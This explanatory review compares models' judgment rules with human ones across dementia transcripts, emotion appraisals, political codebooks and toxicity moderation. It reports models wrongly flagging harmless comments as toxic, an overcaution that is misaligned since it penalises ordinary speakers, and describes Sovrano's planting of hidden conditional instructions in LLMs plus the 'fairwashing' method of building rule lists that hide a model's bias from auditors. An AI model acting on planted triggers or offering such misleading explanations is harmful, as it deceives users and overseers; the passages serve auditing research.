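When a model's rule differs from the human one, the difference can be an error, an improvement or neither, depending on the standard used to judge it. In a study of dementia, researchers could check both people and models against a clinical diagnosis. In a study of emotions, the only standard was people's own ratings, and in a study of political texts, it was a written codebook.

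### Recognising dementia from a picture description

Peled-Cohen and colleagues used 514 transcripts from a standard clinical test in which the speaker describes a drawing of a boy on a stool taking cookies from a jar while his mother dries dishes next to an overflowing sink. In 283 of the transcripts, the speaker had been diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease.

Twenty-seven non-experts judged by intuition whether each speaker was healthy or had dementia. They were 22 to 36 years old, mostly students, and none was a native English speaker. Ten of them judged each transcript, and the majority answer became the human label. The researchers report no ties, which is odd given the even number of voters and their low agreement. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro received similar instructions, and their majority answer became the model label.

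A neurologist and a neuropsychologist helped the researchers define 38 yes-or-no features, such as whether the speaker mentions the mother or uses vague words. GPT-4o marked the transcripts for these features. From a check of ten transcripts, the researchers estimated a 90% chance that its marks were at least as good as a human marker's. They left out five features that rarely occurred and fitted separate logistic regressions to the human labels, the models' labels and the diagnoses.

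The table lists every feature with a significant weight for people or for the diagnoses. A positive weight points towards dementia, and a dash means no significant effect.

| Feature | People | Models | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague language | +0.57 | +2.96 | +1.09 |
| Short sentences | −0.57 | – | +0.60 |
| Mentions the girl | −0.57 | −1.82 | −1.17 |
| Mentions the mother | −0.76 | – | −1.47 |
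| Mentions the weather | – | – | −1.57 |
| Light-hearted tone | – | +0.83 | +0.93 |
| Describes actions more than objects | – | −0.76 | −0.59 |
| Plausible speculation | – | – | +0.72 |

Short sentences raised the odds of a dementia diagnosis by a factor of 1.8 but lowered the odds that people suspected dementia by more than 40%. Readers may have mistaken them for clear speech, perhaps especially when reading in a second language. The sizes of the weights are hard to compare between columns because a more consistent judge tends to have larger weights for every feature.

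The researchers conclude that people relied on a few cues, while the models used a richer set closer to the clinical one. The weights support this only in part. All four human cues were also related to the diagnoses, three of them in the right direction. The models shared four cues with the diagnoses, all in the right direction, but also used nine that had no significant relation to the diagnoses, including disfluencies (such as repeated "uh"s and abandoned sentences) and a sad tone. Neither people nor models made significant use of the weather, which had the largest weight for the diagnoses.

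The people may also have used more than four cues, since their labels were so inconsistent that a regression could easily miss weak effects. On transcripts not used for fitting, the human rule matched the human label only 60% of the time, barely better than the roughly 56% from always answering "healthy". The models' rule matched the models' label 84% of the time. Some of the four human cues are also uncertain. The weights for mentioning the girl and the mother were only just significant, and the regressions used a procedure that selects the strongest features first, which makes chance effects look more reliable than they are.

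### When differing from people is an improvement

The strongest evidence in the models' favour comes from the 209 of 514 transcripts on which they and the people disagreed. Because there were only two possible labels, one side matched the diagnosis each time, the models on 121 transcripts and the people on 88. A lead of 33 would arise by chance about 2% or 3% of the time if every transcript were independent, but some patients contributed several, so the true figure is somewhat higher.

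Overall, the models matched the diagnosis on roughly 69% of transcripts, and people matched it on roughly 63%. The models and people agreed with each other on only 59%, so the models' labels were closer to the diagnoses than to the human labels. A researcher who had only the human labels would report 59% agreement and count 121 of the models' correct answers as mistakes. Training the models to copy people would then lower the models' accuracy by about six percentage points.

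The models could still learn from people. They missed 40% of the diagnosed cases, about as many as people did (43%). In the 88 transcripts that people got right and the models got wrong, the models answered "healthy" whenever there was no hesitation, repetition, grammatical error or disfluency. They seem to overlook patients who still speak fluently, some of whom people caught.

The advantage also depends on the purpose. A tool for detecting dementia should be judged against the diagnosis, although the diagnosis rests on evidence that a transcript doesn't contain. If a charity wants to know which changes in speech would worry a patient's family, the right standard is what ordinary people perceive, including their misreading of short sentences. A model that interprets those sentences correctly would give the charity the wrong answer.

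### What people said they had noticed

After the task, Peled-Cohen and colleagues asked the participants whether any patterns in the texts had helped them, and 18 of the 27 answered. Ten mentioned repeated ideas, nine the level of detail and seven disfluencies, none of which appears in the rule fitted to the human labels. Only two people mentioned short sentences, and one each mentioned the girl and the mother. The researchers did not count vague language separately, though a few people mentioned trouble finding words. One participant took "overly short" descriptions as a sign of dementia, although for the group as a whole short sentences counted towards a healthy label.

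The researchers conclude that people may not rely on the cues they think they rely on. This is plausible, but the comparison supports it less than it seems to, because the fitted rule describes the majority vote of ten people, while each report describes one person. If one reader relies on repetition and another on hesitation, both can report their cues correctly even if neither cue shows up clearly in the group's rule. Opposite uses of the same cue can also cancel out. For example, some participants saw a detailed description as a sign of health, and others as a sign of dementia.

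Disfluencies correlated with the human labels when considered alone, but they added nothing significant once the regression included other features such as vague language. The seven people who mentioned disfluencies may therefore have been partly right. "Level of detail" was not among the 38 features. A fairer test would be to fit a rule to each participant's own labels and compare it with that participant's report. The instructions mention 180 transcripts per person, which should be enough to detect a cue that someone relied on heavily.

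### How people and models tell emotions apart

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), by researchers at Pennsylvania State University, covers a task where no diagnosis can settle disagreements. The researchers wrote 270 everyday scenarios for 15 emotions. Each prompt contains a situation, the emotion the person felt and an instruction to rate the situation from 1 to 11 on one of 17 dimensions, such as how pleasant it was or how much effort it took. Psychologists call such evaluations appraisals, and the questions come from a 1985 study by Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth.

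Seventy-two people in the United States rated 30 scenarios each. The eight models were o4-mini, GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Phi 4, Muse Glimmer, QwQ and DeepSeek R1. The main experiment did not require classification, because the prompt reveals the emotion. The researchers used the ratings to find which dimensions separate one emotion from another, such as guilt from anger. The result shows how a model or a group of people distinguishes the two emotions, but it may not be the rule they would use to label a text.

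| | People | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying one of 15 emotions from the ratings (F1) | 0.26 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Telling two emotions apart from the ratings (balanced accuracy) | 0.76 | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Effective number of dimensions per pair of emotions | 9.1 | 2.8 to 4.0 |
| Correlation between stated and inferred criteria | 0.06 | up to 0.55 |

The effective number of dimensions depends on how evenly a fitted classifier spreads importance over the 17 dimensions. It would be four if four dimensions mattered equally and the rest didn't matter. For a typical pair of emotions, three or four dimensions are enough to separate a model's ratings, while the differences between people's ratings are spread over about nine.

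The models also rated different scenarios for the same emotion more alike than people did, and they kept different emotions further apart. For example, a person's appraisals might differ considerably between guilt over a forgotten birthday and guilt over a car accident, whereas a model would tend to rate the two more alike. The models' ratings for a given emotion were also closer to one another than those of randomly formed groups of people. GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash separated the emotions most sharply, so the newer and more capable models were less like people in this respect.

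Noise in the human data could produce some of these differences. Each scenario was assigned to eight participants, but some ratings were missing or excluded, leaving an average of only 3.7 per scenario. Random variation in so few ratings makes emotions harder to tell apart and can spread importance over dimensions that don't matter. The researchers report that their results hold when they control for this sampling noise. They also split the participants into random halves and found that the average ratings for each emotion correlated at 0.91 between the halves, so the human averages are fairly stable.

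The conditions differed, since people rated all 17 dimensions for a scenario while the models answered a separate query for each dimension. GPT-4o wrote many of the scenarios, and although people checked and edited them, they may lean towards typical situations that are easy for models to rate. Averaging the human ratings removes much of the difference between individuals, so the comparison covers how ratings vary between situations.

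### Stated and inferred criteria for emotions

The researchers also asked people and models to rank the dimensions by how well they separate two emotions. They compared these stated criteria with the dimensions that actually separated the ratings, which they measured with Cliff's delta:

δ = P(A > B) − P(A < B)

A is the rating of a random scenario for one emotion, and B is the same for the other emotion. Suppose the scenarios are rated on how far the person caused the situation. With 18 scenarios each for guilt and anger, there are 324 pairs. If the guilt scenario gets the higher rating in 270 of them and the lower rating in 27, delta is (270 − 27) / 324, or 0.75. A delta near 1 or −1 means the dimension separates the emotions almost perfectly, and a delta of 0 means neither emotion tends to get higher ratings.

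People's stated and inferred rankings were practically unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06 that was not statistically significant. All eight models had significant correlations, up to 0.55 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A second method, which inferred the criteria from a fitted classifier, found correlations of 0.04 for people and up to 0.43 for models.

As in the dementia study, the human ratings are averages over several people. Someone can correctly rank the dimensions for their own experience of guilt without matching the group's average. The low correlation therefore shows that people's statements are a poor guide to the group's criteria, but each person may still be right about their own.

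The models' higher correlations may not come from insight into their own processing either. A model's training text includes a great deal about emotions, including psychological theories that describe guilt as a feeling of responsibility for harm. The model could use the same theories both to rate scenarios and to rank dimensions. If one model's stated ranking fit another model's ratings as well as its own, that would show that the rankings reflect shared knowledge about emotions. Even so, this result is better than those from some of the artificial tasks described earlier, where models could follow a rule but not state it.

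The sharp boundaries don't depend on naming the emotion in the prompt. When the prompt left out the name, the models inferred an emotion other than the intended one 47% of the time on average. But in the scenarios that a model read as intended, its ratings still separated the emotions more sharply than people's did. Asking the models to answer as people of different nationalities hardly changed this. Assigning them personality traits reduced the separation, but the traits that reduced it most also moved the ratings further from human ones.

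Chatbot training doesn't seem to cause the low variation within each emotion or the gaps between emotions. The researchers tested versions of Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model, that its developers had saved at different stages of training. Variation within each emotion was already low after the initial training on large amounts of text. The gaps between emotions grew most after the next stage, which used material rich in reasoning. Later training to follow instructions made little difference to the variation or the gaps.

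No external fact determines how many dimensions people ought to use, so there is no basis for calling 9.1 too many or 3 too few. The researchers suggest that the models' uniformity may help in repetitive annotation, where consistent labels are useful. It could do harm in emotional support, because a model with one typical pattern for guilt may give advice that doesn't fit a particular user.

### Definitions attached to the wrong labels

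A model given a codebook should apply its written definitions, but ordinary tests can't show whether it does. If the codebook defines a rally and the model labels a report of one "rally", the model may have followed the definition or just used what it already associates with the word. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguished these possibilities by moving every definition to a different label. The definition of a rally might now appear under "march", for example. A model that follows the codebook should then label a report of a rally "march", while one that relies on the familiar meaning should still label it "rally".

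The comparison used three datasets with human labels: US news reports of protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, averaged over ten rearrangements of the definitions, with 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | Labels | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Matched neither | Gave no valid label |
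|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

On all three datasets, the model kept the original label more often than it followed the moved definition. Choosing at random would match the moved definition 12.5% of the time for the eight protest labels, slightly more often than Mistral did, and 8.3% of the time for the 12 violence labels.

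Moving the definitions evidently still affected the model's labelling, even though the model mostly didn't follow them. With the correct codebook, it scored 0.545 on the Pakistan data (a weighted F1, which counts each label in proportion to its frequency). With the definitions moved, it kept the original label for only about a fifth of the texts, and most of its answers matched neither the definition nor the original label. The two measures differ, but the drop is too large for that to explain.

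A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did somewhat better in a smaller test with 200 texts per dataset and a single rearrangement. It followed the moved definition on 24.5% of the texts in both the protest and Pakistan datasets, but kept the original label on 57.0% and 45.0%, respectively. It never followed the moved definition on the manifestos.

The test may be unreasonable, since a human coder who found the definition of a rally under "march" might assume it was a mistake and keep using the words normally. Mishra and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know how many would follow the rearranged codebook. They present the rearrangements as a diagnostic test, not as a realistic set of categories, and acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether a model can learn a new boundary for a category.

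Label names seem to be part of the problem. In a related test, the researchers swapped the definitions of two labels but left the original labels on the examples in the prompt. When they replaced the familiar label names with neutral identifiers, Mistral's score for following the swapped definitions rose from 0.22 to 0.48 on the protest data, but only from 0.37 to 0.40 on the Pakistan data.

### Why accuracy can rise without the codebook

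Developers often improve a classifier by training it further on human labels. Mishra and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset, and performance with the correct codebook improved in all six cases. However, the training taught the models to reproduce the original labels rather than follow the codebook more closely. When the researchers moved the definitions, the trained models kept the original label more often than they had before training, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. They followed the moved definitions less often on the protest data, and more often in only one case, by 2.0 points.

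Adding labelled examples to the prompt had a similar effect. For each text, the researchers looked up the most similar texts in the training data and showed them to the model with their human labels. On the Pakistan test set, 20 such examples raised Mistral's score from 0.548 to 0.774. The same examples without the codebook gave 0.778, so including the written definitions alongside the examples did not improve the score.

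The language model contributed little of this gain. The researchers also gave each text the most common label among its retrieved examples, without using a language model. On the Pakistan and manifesto data, this vote achieved 74% to 93% of Mistral's improvement. The language models were most useful when the examples had competing labels.

The examples could also override the definitions. In another test, the researchers swapped two labels in the examples only. When the prompt contained just the examples, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the other label on 71% of the relevant manifesto sentences. Adding the correct codebook cut this to 9%, but on the Pakistan data it reduced switching only from 89% to 79%. On both datasets, when the researchers swapped the definitions to match the examples, the models usually followed the new meanings nearly as well as the original ones.

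A model can become more accurate and still fail to follow the codebook, because researchers measure accuracy against past human labels. Suppose a project used to count riots as protests and now excludes violent events. If the developers rewrite the definition but keep the old examples, the model may go on labelling riots as protests and still score well against the old labels. To see the error, the researchers would need texts whose labels differ under the old and new definitions.

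The tests covered only English political texts and open models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024. Stronger models may follow unusual definitions more reliably.

### Narrower and broader definitions of toxicity

Casanova and colleagues used a more realistic kind of wrong definition by applying a definition from one toxicity dataset to another. For example, they used a definition of hate speech to label toxic messages in general. They report that models flagged fewer texts when the definition was too narrow and more when it was broader. This seems to contradict the finding that models rarely follow moved definitions.

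The two results are compatible because a model can flag fewer texts without applying the narrower definition. In the invented example, the model flags 98, 90, 40 and 2 comments in the four rows. Suppose a new policy covers only comments that contain an insult and name a social group. A model that applied this policy perfectly would flag nearly all the comments in the first row and none in the others. But a model could respond to the stricter wording by raising its threshold for all comments. If it lowered the log-odds by the same amount in each row until it flagged about 98 comments in total, it would flag about 68, 28, 3 and 0. Both models would flag about the same number of comments, but the second would miss many that the policy covers and flag about 31 that it doesn't.

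Comparing rules fitted to the labels before and after the change would show whether the threshold had risen or the definition had changed. A higher threshold would leave the weights unchanged, while the new definition would give much more weight to the combination of an insult and a group name.

Memorised test texts don't seem to explain why some models were more accurate than others. Casanova and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a text and used three measures of how closely its continuation matched the rest. None of the three showed a positive relation to accuracy. The match between a model's own idea of toxicity and the dataset's definition, described earlier, predicted accuracy better. Errors made with high confidence were the hardest to correct with a better prompt. A platform with an unusual policy may therefore gain more from choosing a model whose idea of toxicity is close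 to that policy than from rewriting the prompt.

### Where the findings agree and conflict

In these studies, a model's criteria were fairly stable and hard to change with a prompt. In the emotion study, the models kept their sharp boundaries when they took on different nationalities. In the political texts, they kept using the familiar meanings of terms even when the codebook contradicted them. Whether this stability is good depends on the standard used to judge the model. A model is better at detecting dementia if it doesn't misread short sentences as people do, but it fails at the user's task if it applies its own meaning of "protest" instead of the codebook's.

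Studies conflict on whether models use more criteria than people or fewer. In the dementia study, the models had 13 significant features and people had four. In the emotion study, the models' ratings differed along three or four dimensions and people's along nine. The tasks differ, so both findings may be right, but human inconsistency could also produce both. Random variation in labels makes weak effects harder to detect, which lowers the number of significant features. It can also spread importance over more dimensions, which raises the effective number of dimensions. A researcher could check this by adding random errors to the models' answers until they were as inconsistent as people's, then counting the features and dimensions again. The emotion study controlled for sampling noise, but the dementia study has no comparable check.

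The findings also don't show whether newer models judge more like people. The dementia study used models from 2024 and earlier, and the tests with moved definitions used open models of about the same age. Only the emotion study includes models from 2026. The most capable of these separated emotions more sharply than the older models did, which made them less like people.

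## When a difference is a social bias

In the invented example, the model flags 40 of the 100 comments that name a group without insulting anyone, and people flag 10. Before calling this difference a social bias, a researcher has to show that the feature behind it names a social group or stands in for one, that the task gives no reason to use that feature, and that the effect remains after allowing for other features. The bias is implicit if the model's stated rule leaves it out, as "toxic if the comment insults someone" does.

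### Applying the three conditions

The feature "names a social group" clearly meets the first condition, but it combines all groups. Suppose the 100 comments name four groups, with 25 comments about each. If the model flags ten comments about each group, it penalises people for mentioning any group. If it flags 22 about one group and five to seven about each of the others, it is biased mainly against that one group, which the combined feature doesn't show. Other features, such as dialect, a first name or a religious custom, point to a group only indirectly. A researcher can check such a feature by asking people which group, if any, they associate with it.

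The task's definition determines whether there is a reason to use the feature. A model that detects dementia may reasonably use a patient's age, because age affects the risk. A definition of hate speech usually requires a protected group as the target, so the model has to detect group names, but it has no reason to flag a comment that names a group without attacking it. However, a comment can attack a group without an insult, such as by demanding that its members be deported. The researcher should therefore read the 30 comments that only the model flags and check whether the definition covers any of them.

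The balanced set already controls for insults. Among comments without one, the model flags 40 of the 100 that name a group and 2% of those that don't, a gap of 38 percentage points. But suppose, as before, that 30 of the 40 flagged comments sound angry and none of the 60 passed ones do. The model then flags 10 of the 70 calm comments that name a group, or 14%. If the comments with no insult and no group name are all calm, the gap among calm comments is only 12 points, so most of the apparent bias was due to anger.

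Controlling for a feature can also hide a real bias. If a language model marked which comments are angry, it may have done so more readily for comments that mention certain groups, and controlling for anger would then hide part of the bias. Having people mark the tone with the group names blacked out would be safer. Replacing the group names and collecting the model's labels again, as described earlier, avoids the problem because the tone stays nearly the same.

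### When people share the bias

A comparison with human labels can't reveal a bias that the labellers share. Suppose people had flagged the same 40 comments in this row that the model flagged. Agreement would rise from 89.75% to 97.25%, and a group name would have a weight of 0.225 for people and 0.23 for the model. The comparison would show almost no difference, although the model would treat these comments as before.

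If the task gives no reason to use a feature, the right weight for it is zero, even if people give it some weight. In the original example, the group weight is 0.23 for the model and 0.075 for people. The difference, 0.155, leaves out the bias that the model shares with people.

The researcher can also test the human labels by editing the comments. One set of readers labels the original comments, and another labels the same comments with the group names changed. If the share of comments labeled toxic changes, the human standard depends on the group too. Readers who belong to the groups mentioned may also notice hostility, or harmless usage, that other readers miss.

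### Recovering planted rules

Nobody knows every bias in a real model, so it is hard to tell whether an extraction method has missed one. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (XAI stands for explainable AI), solved this by planting rules in five models and testing which methods could recover them. The paper's first version called the planted behaviours "bias". The latest version avoids the word because the behaviours concern how a model writes about a topic, not how it treats social groups.

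Each model wrote explanations of about 4,200 to 10,500 topics related to climate, health and gender equality. It also rated each topic from 1 to 5 on 11 traits, such as how common, controversial or positive the topic is. A program then added a hidden instruction whenever a topic's ratings met a condition. In the simplest case, the model wrote several paragraphs about very common topics and one sentence about all others. In a second case, it wrote at length about topics that were uncommon and fairly positive, and gave the most positive of these a negative slant. A third case kept these conditions and added convoluted wording if a topic scored 1, 3 or 5 for spanning several fields. Each model had 14 planted rules, counting each affected property of the text separately.

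SHAP, the first method, measures how much each feature contributes to a prediction. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. With two features, the contribution of a group name is:

φ(group) = ½ [v(group) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(group, insult) − v(insult)]

Here v is the average prediction when only the features in brackets are known. The model flags 57.5% of all 400 comments, 69% of those that name a group, 21% of those without an insult and 40% of those that name a group without an insult. For a comment of this last kind, the group name therefore contributes ½ (0.69 − 0.575) + ½ (0.40 − 0.21), or about 0.15, and the absence of an insult contributes about −0.33. The average absolute contribution over all the comments is 0.365 for insults and 0.115 for group names. SHAP thus shows that group names matter, but not that they matter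 most when there is no insult.

RuleFit, the ordinary rule-extraction method in the comparison, produces conditions. It grows many small trees, turns their branches into candidate rules and fits a weighted sum of these rules to the outputs. A penalty on the weights removes most of the rules by reducing their weights to zero. RuleSHAP, Sovrano's own method, combines RuleFit with SHAP. It is more likely to use features with high SHAP values when it grows the trees, and it gives rules built on those features a smaller penalty. It also ranks rules by weight alone, whereas RuleFit ranks rules lower if they apply to very few cases. A bias may affect only a small share of the inputs, so RuleFit could rank the rule that describes it too low.

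The table shows how many times a method's top-ranked rule had exactly the planted condition, across all five models. These counts are calculated from the rates in the study.

| Planted condition | Planted rules | Decision tree | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trait | 15 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Two traits together | 25 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Third case, with gaps in a trait's range | 30 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
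| All | 70 | 0 | 22 | 40 |

RuleSHAP found the fewest of the 14 rules for GPT-3.5 Turbo (5) and the most for GPT-4o (11). The other models were GPT-4o mini and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. RuleSHAP's lead was largest for conditions that combine two traits, as the bias in the invented example does. The results for the third case probably overstate both methods' performance, since some of its rules keep the simpler two-trait conditions.

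Sovrano also checked whether the top rule picked out the same topics as the planted one, even if its condition was different. On this measure, the methods were nearly equal, with a median correlation of 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. A rule can therefore accurately predict when a behaviour occurs without identifying its cause. For a social bias, the rule could be based on the tone of a comment when the cause is a group name.

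Even the 40 successes came under favourable conditions. The planted rules used the same trait ratings that the extraction methods received, whereas a real bias may depend on something nobody recorded. RuleSHAP also returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model. An auditor who doesn't know which bias to look for has to decide which rules to take seriously, and Sovrano recommends treating them as hypotheses to test by changing the inputs. Researchers could adapt the experiment to social bias by instructing a moderation model to flag calm comments about one group, then checking whether their procedure finds that instruction.

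### Topics behind false toxicity labels

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied real models that label harmless comments toxic, a fault similar to the one in the invented example. A comment counted as harmless if people hadn't labelled it toxic, so the study can't detect a bias that the labellers share.

Offensive terms explain only part of the problem. On comments from news websites, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 49% of the harmless comments with an offensive term and 5.6% of those without one. But harmless comments without an offensive term are far more common, so they accounted for 70% of the false alarms. When asked to explain such labels, models gave generic answers.

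The researchers therefore looked for topics that the models associate with these comments. For each model, they took up to 5,000 short comments that it had wrongly flagged and that contained no offensive terms. They then prompted the same model to describe who had probably written each comment and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better", GPT-4 Turbo described a heated argument in an online forum. A program extracted 17 recurring topics from these scenarios, and the researchers added eight on race, gender and political party.

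Next, the researchers measured whether each scenario was closer in meaning to a topic than the original comment was. A topic's score is the share of scenarios that moved closer minus the share that moved away. If 70% moved closer to politics and 30% moved away, politics scores 0.4. They then calculated the same score for harmless comments that the model had passed, and subtracted it from the first score. A positive result means the model brings in the topic more often when it wrongly flags a comment than when it correctly passes one.

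Debate, conspiracy and politics were clearly linked to wrongly flagged comments in all three models tested. The link was strongest in GPT-4 Turbo, while Llama 3.1 8B stood out for the internet and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most balanced. Race and gender had much weaker links. The link for Black people was close to zero in every model, and women were associated slightly more with wrongly flagged comments in Llama.

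The scenarios don't show that a topic caused the label, since a model could flag a comment for some other reason and generate a political argument only when asked for a setting. Wang and colleagues therefore tested this more directly by placing an introduction, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:", before each of 5,000 harmless comments and asking for new ratings. The table gives the share of these comments that each model wrongly flagged.

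| Who made the comment | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone (neutral) | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| A colleague, about the workplace | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| A politician, about politics | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| A Democrat, about politics | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| A Republican, about politics | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

All three models flagged the same comments more often when they came from a Republican than from a Democrat. The difference was 8 comments out of 5,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, 39 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 44 for Llama. The models rank differently on the two tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the most balanced scenarios but was affected most by the political introduction, while GPT-4 Turbo was affected least despite having the strongest political associations. Imagined scenarios are therefore useful for finding candidate features, but they are a poor measure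 of how much a feature affects the labels.

Debate and conspiracy aren't social groups, so an association with them doesn't meet the first condition for a social bias. The party comparison comes closer, because it names a group and keeps the comment the same. But people labelled the comments without seeing the introductions, and context can change what a comment means. We don't know whether human readers would also have judged the same comment more harshly if it came from a Republican.

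### Scores from tests that build no rule

Many studies look for bias without extracting a rule. Wang and colleagues describe one such method, which Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues used in 2025. It adapts a psychological test of association to language models. The model assigns names typical of men or women to words such as "science", and the bias score is the difference in how often it assigns each kind of name to a word. Bai and colleagues also asked models to make decisions that require comparing people.

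However, names are imperfect cues. According to *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026), a name can suggest gender, religion and region at once, but it reveals little about age or wealth. The test uses characteristics instead, such as "Person A has wrinkles" or "Person A prays namaz". Its questions come from BBQ, an established bias test, and an Indian version of BBQ. In the main condition, the text doesn't contain enough information to answer questions such as "Who has trouble remembering things?", so the correct answer is "unknown".

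The test's design addresses all three conditions for a bias. Annotators named the group they associated with each of 140 candidate cues, and the researchers kept the 60 on which agreement was substantial. They removed questions that a cue might legitimately help answer, such as who walks faster when a cue for age concerns walking. When they replaced the cues with neutral statements, such as "Person A has a blue pen", the eight open-weight models correctly answered "unknown" at least 93% of the time, so the question format can't explain their errors with the cues.

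The bias score is the share of answers that fit a stereotype minus the share that go against it. It ranges from −1 to 1, and "unknown" answers count for neither side.

| Model | "Unknown", group stated | "Unknown", group implied | Bias, group stated | Bias, group implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open-weight models (mean) | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
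| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

For the open-weight models, the average bias was six times higher when the text only implied the group. Out of 100 such questions, they gave about 52 stereotyped answers, 21 that went against the stereotype and 27 correct ones. Bias scores ranged from 0.23 for Mistral-7B to 0.39 for Llama 3.3 70B, so a larger model wasn't necessarily less biased. The average score was highest for caste (0.60), followed by socio-economic status (0.43) and age (0.30), and lowest for gender.

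The three commercial models behaved differently, although Vedula and colleagues tested them on only 600 samples. All three guessed more often when the group was implied, but only Claude's bias score rose. GPT-5-mini answered "unknown" on fewer than half the questions, yet its guesses didn't become more stereotypical.

These scores show that a cue can influence a model's answers, but not how the model treats that cue in another task. A model that scores 0.6 for caste may never be given text about caste in the task it is used for, and a model with a low score for religion may still flag calm comments about Muslims. A rule extracted from the moderation labels could describe when and how often this happens, just as the PAC trees linked gender bias to particular occupations, such as nursing.

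A rule can refer only to recorded features. The feature "names a social group" would miss a comment about "people who pray five times a day", which implies a group without naming it. Tests such as ImplicitBBQ can suggest cues like this to record before anyone fits a rule.

### Harmless-looking rules for biased models

The most serious objection to using extracted rules as evidence about bias is that a rule can closely match a biased model and still look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a company could do this on purpose. Their program, LaundryML, searches for a rule list that makes the following sum as small as possible:

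(1 − β) × (share of labels that differ from the model's) + β × (gap between groups) + λ × (number of rules)

The gap is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. With β at zero, the program searches only for a short rule with high fidelity. Raising β makes the gap smaller but lowers fidelity somewhat. The program produces many lists, so the company can pick the most convenient one.

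Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two random forests, one that predicted whether a person's income exceeded $50,000 and one that predicted whether an offender would reoffend. Of the resulting rule lists, they kept those whose gap was at most half the model's and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

| Task | Fidelity of the rule list | Gap in the model | Gap in the rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
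| Income (men and women) | 90.8% | 13 points | 5.8 points |
| Reoffending (by race) | 74.8% | 17 points | 8.0 points |

An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the income model but the least important in the rule list. Explanations of single decisions were even easier to manipulate. For every woman in the test whom the income model had rejected, the program found a rule list that gave her the same decision and showed no gap among similar people. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that belonging to the favoured group would have too.

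A rule can hide a bias without anyone intending it to, as the insult rule shown earlier does with the model's entire 23-point gap between comments that name a group and comments that don't.

How much a rule can hide depends on its fidelity and the size of the smaller group. A rule with fidelity F differs from the model on a share 1 − F of the inputs. If all these differences fall within the smaller group and go in the same direction, the rule can hide a gap of up to:

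(1 − F) / p

Here p is the smaller group's share of the inputs. For the insult rule, the limit is 0.135 / 0.5, or 27 points. For a group that makes up 10% of the inputs, fidelity would have to reach 99.5% to guarantee that the rule hides no more than 5 points. Few rules in this field come close to that fidelity.

An auditor who has the model's labels and knows which group each input concerns can defeat the trick by calculating the gap directly, without any rule. A rejected applicant who sees only the explanation lacks this information. The raw gap also doesn't show whether the task justifies the difference, so the auditor still needs to allow for other features.

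Checking the rule on new cases is less reliable. Aïvodji and colleagues noticed in 2019 that the misleading rules were slightly less faithful on people they hadn't been fitted to, which might have made them detectable. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that such rules can also explain later decisions, and even other models' decisions, so they expect detection to be difficult in practice. Measuring fidelity on disagreement cases helps with the insult rule, which matches the model on only 11 of 41, but it can't expose a rule that hides a bias people share.

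The 2021 study proposes reporting the range of gaps across all high-fidelity rules. In the 400 comments, the insult rule and the insult-or-group rule differ in fidelity by five percentage points. The first shows no gap, and the second shows a gap of 50 points because it flags every comment that names a group and half of the others. A range this wide is a reason not to trust either rule on this question, but readers can't tell from it that the true gap is 23 points.

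Editing the inputs, as described earlier, gives stronger evidence because it tests the model directly. The auditor needs permission to query the model and assurance that it is the one the company uses. The test covers only the cues the auditor edits, so a model whose labels change with dialect but not with group names would pass if the auditor edited only the names.

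## Using the differences to correct the model

Suppose the researcher in the invented example checks the human labels and finds them right, so the model does flag too many comments that name a group but contain no insult. The researcher could then change the model's threshold, prompt or training, or replace the model with an explicit rule. Which of these changes works depends on whether the model's rule differs from the human one in the features it uses, the weights it gives them, its threshold or how consistently it is applied.

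Raising the threshold is the correction that takes the least work. If this lowered the log-odds by the same amount in each row until the model flagged 195 comments in total, as many as people do, it would flag about 95, 78, 21 and 1 in the four rows. Because a new threshold can't correct a difference in weights, the model would still flag twice as many comments in the third row as people do, and it would miss more of the comments with insults.

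The table gives a rough idea of what the other corrections can repair.

| Correction | Feature | Weight | Threshold | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the definition | unreliable | unreliable | roughly | if vague wording was the cause |
| Add examples and principles | if the model can detect the feature | yes | partly | partly |
| Train on corrected labels | if the texts separate the feature from the label | same condition | yes | partly |
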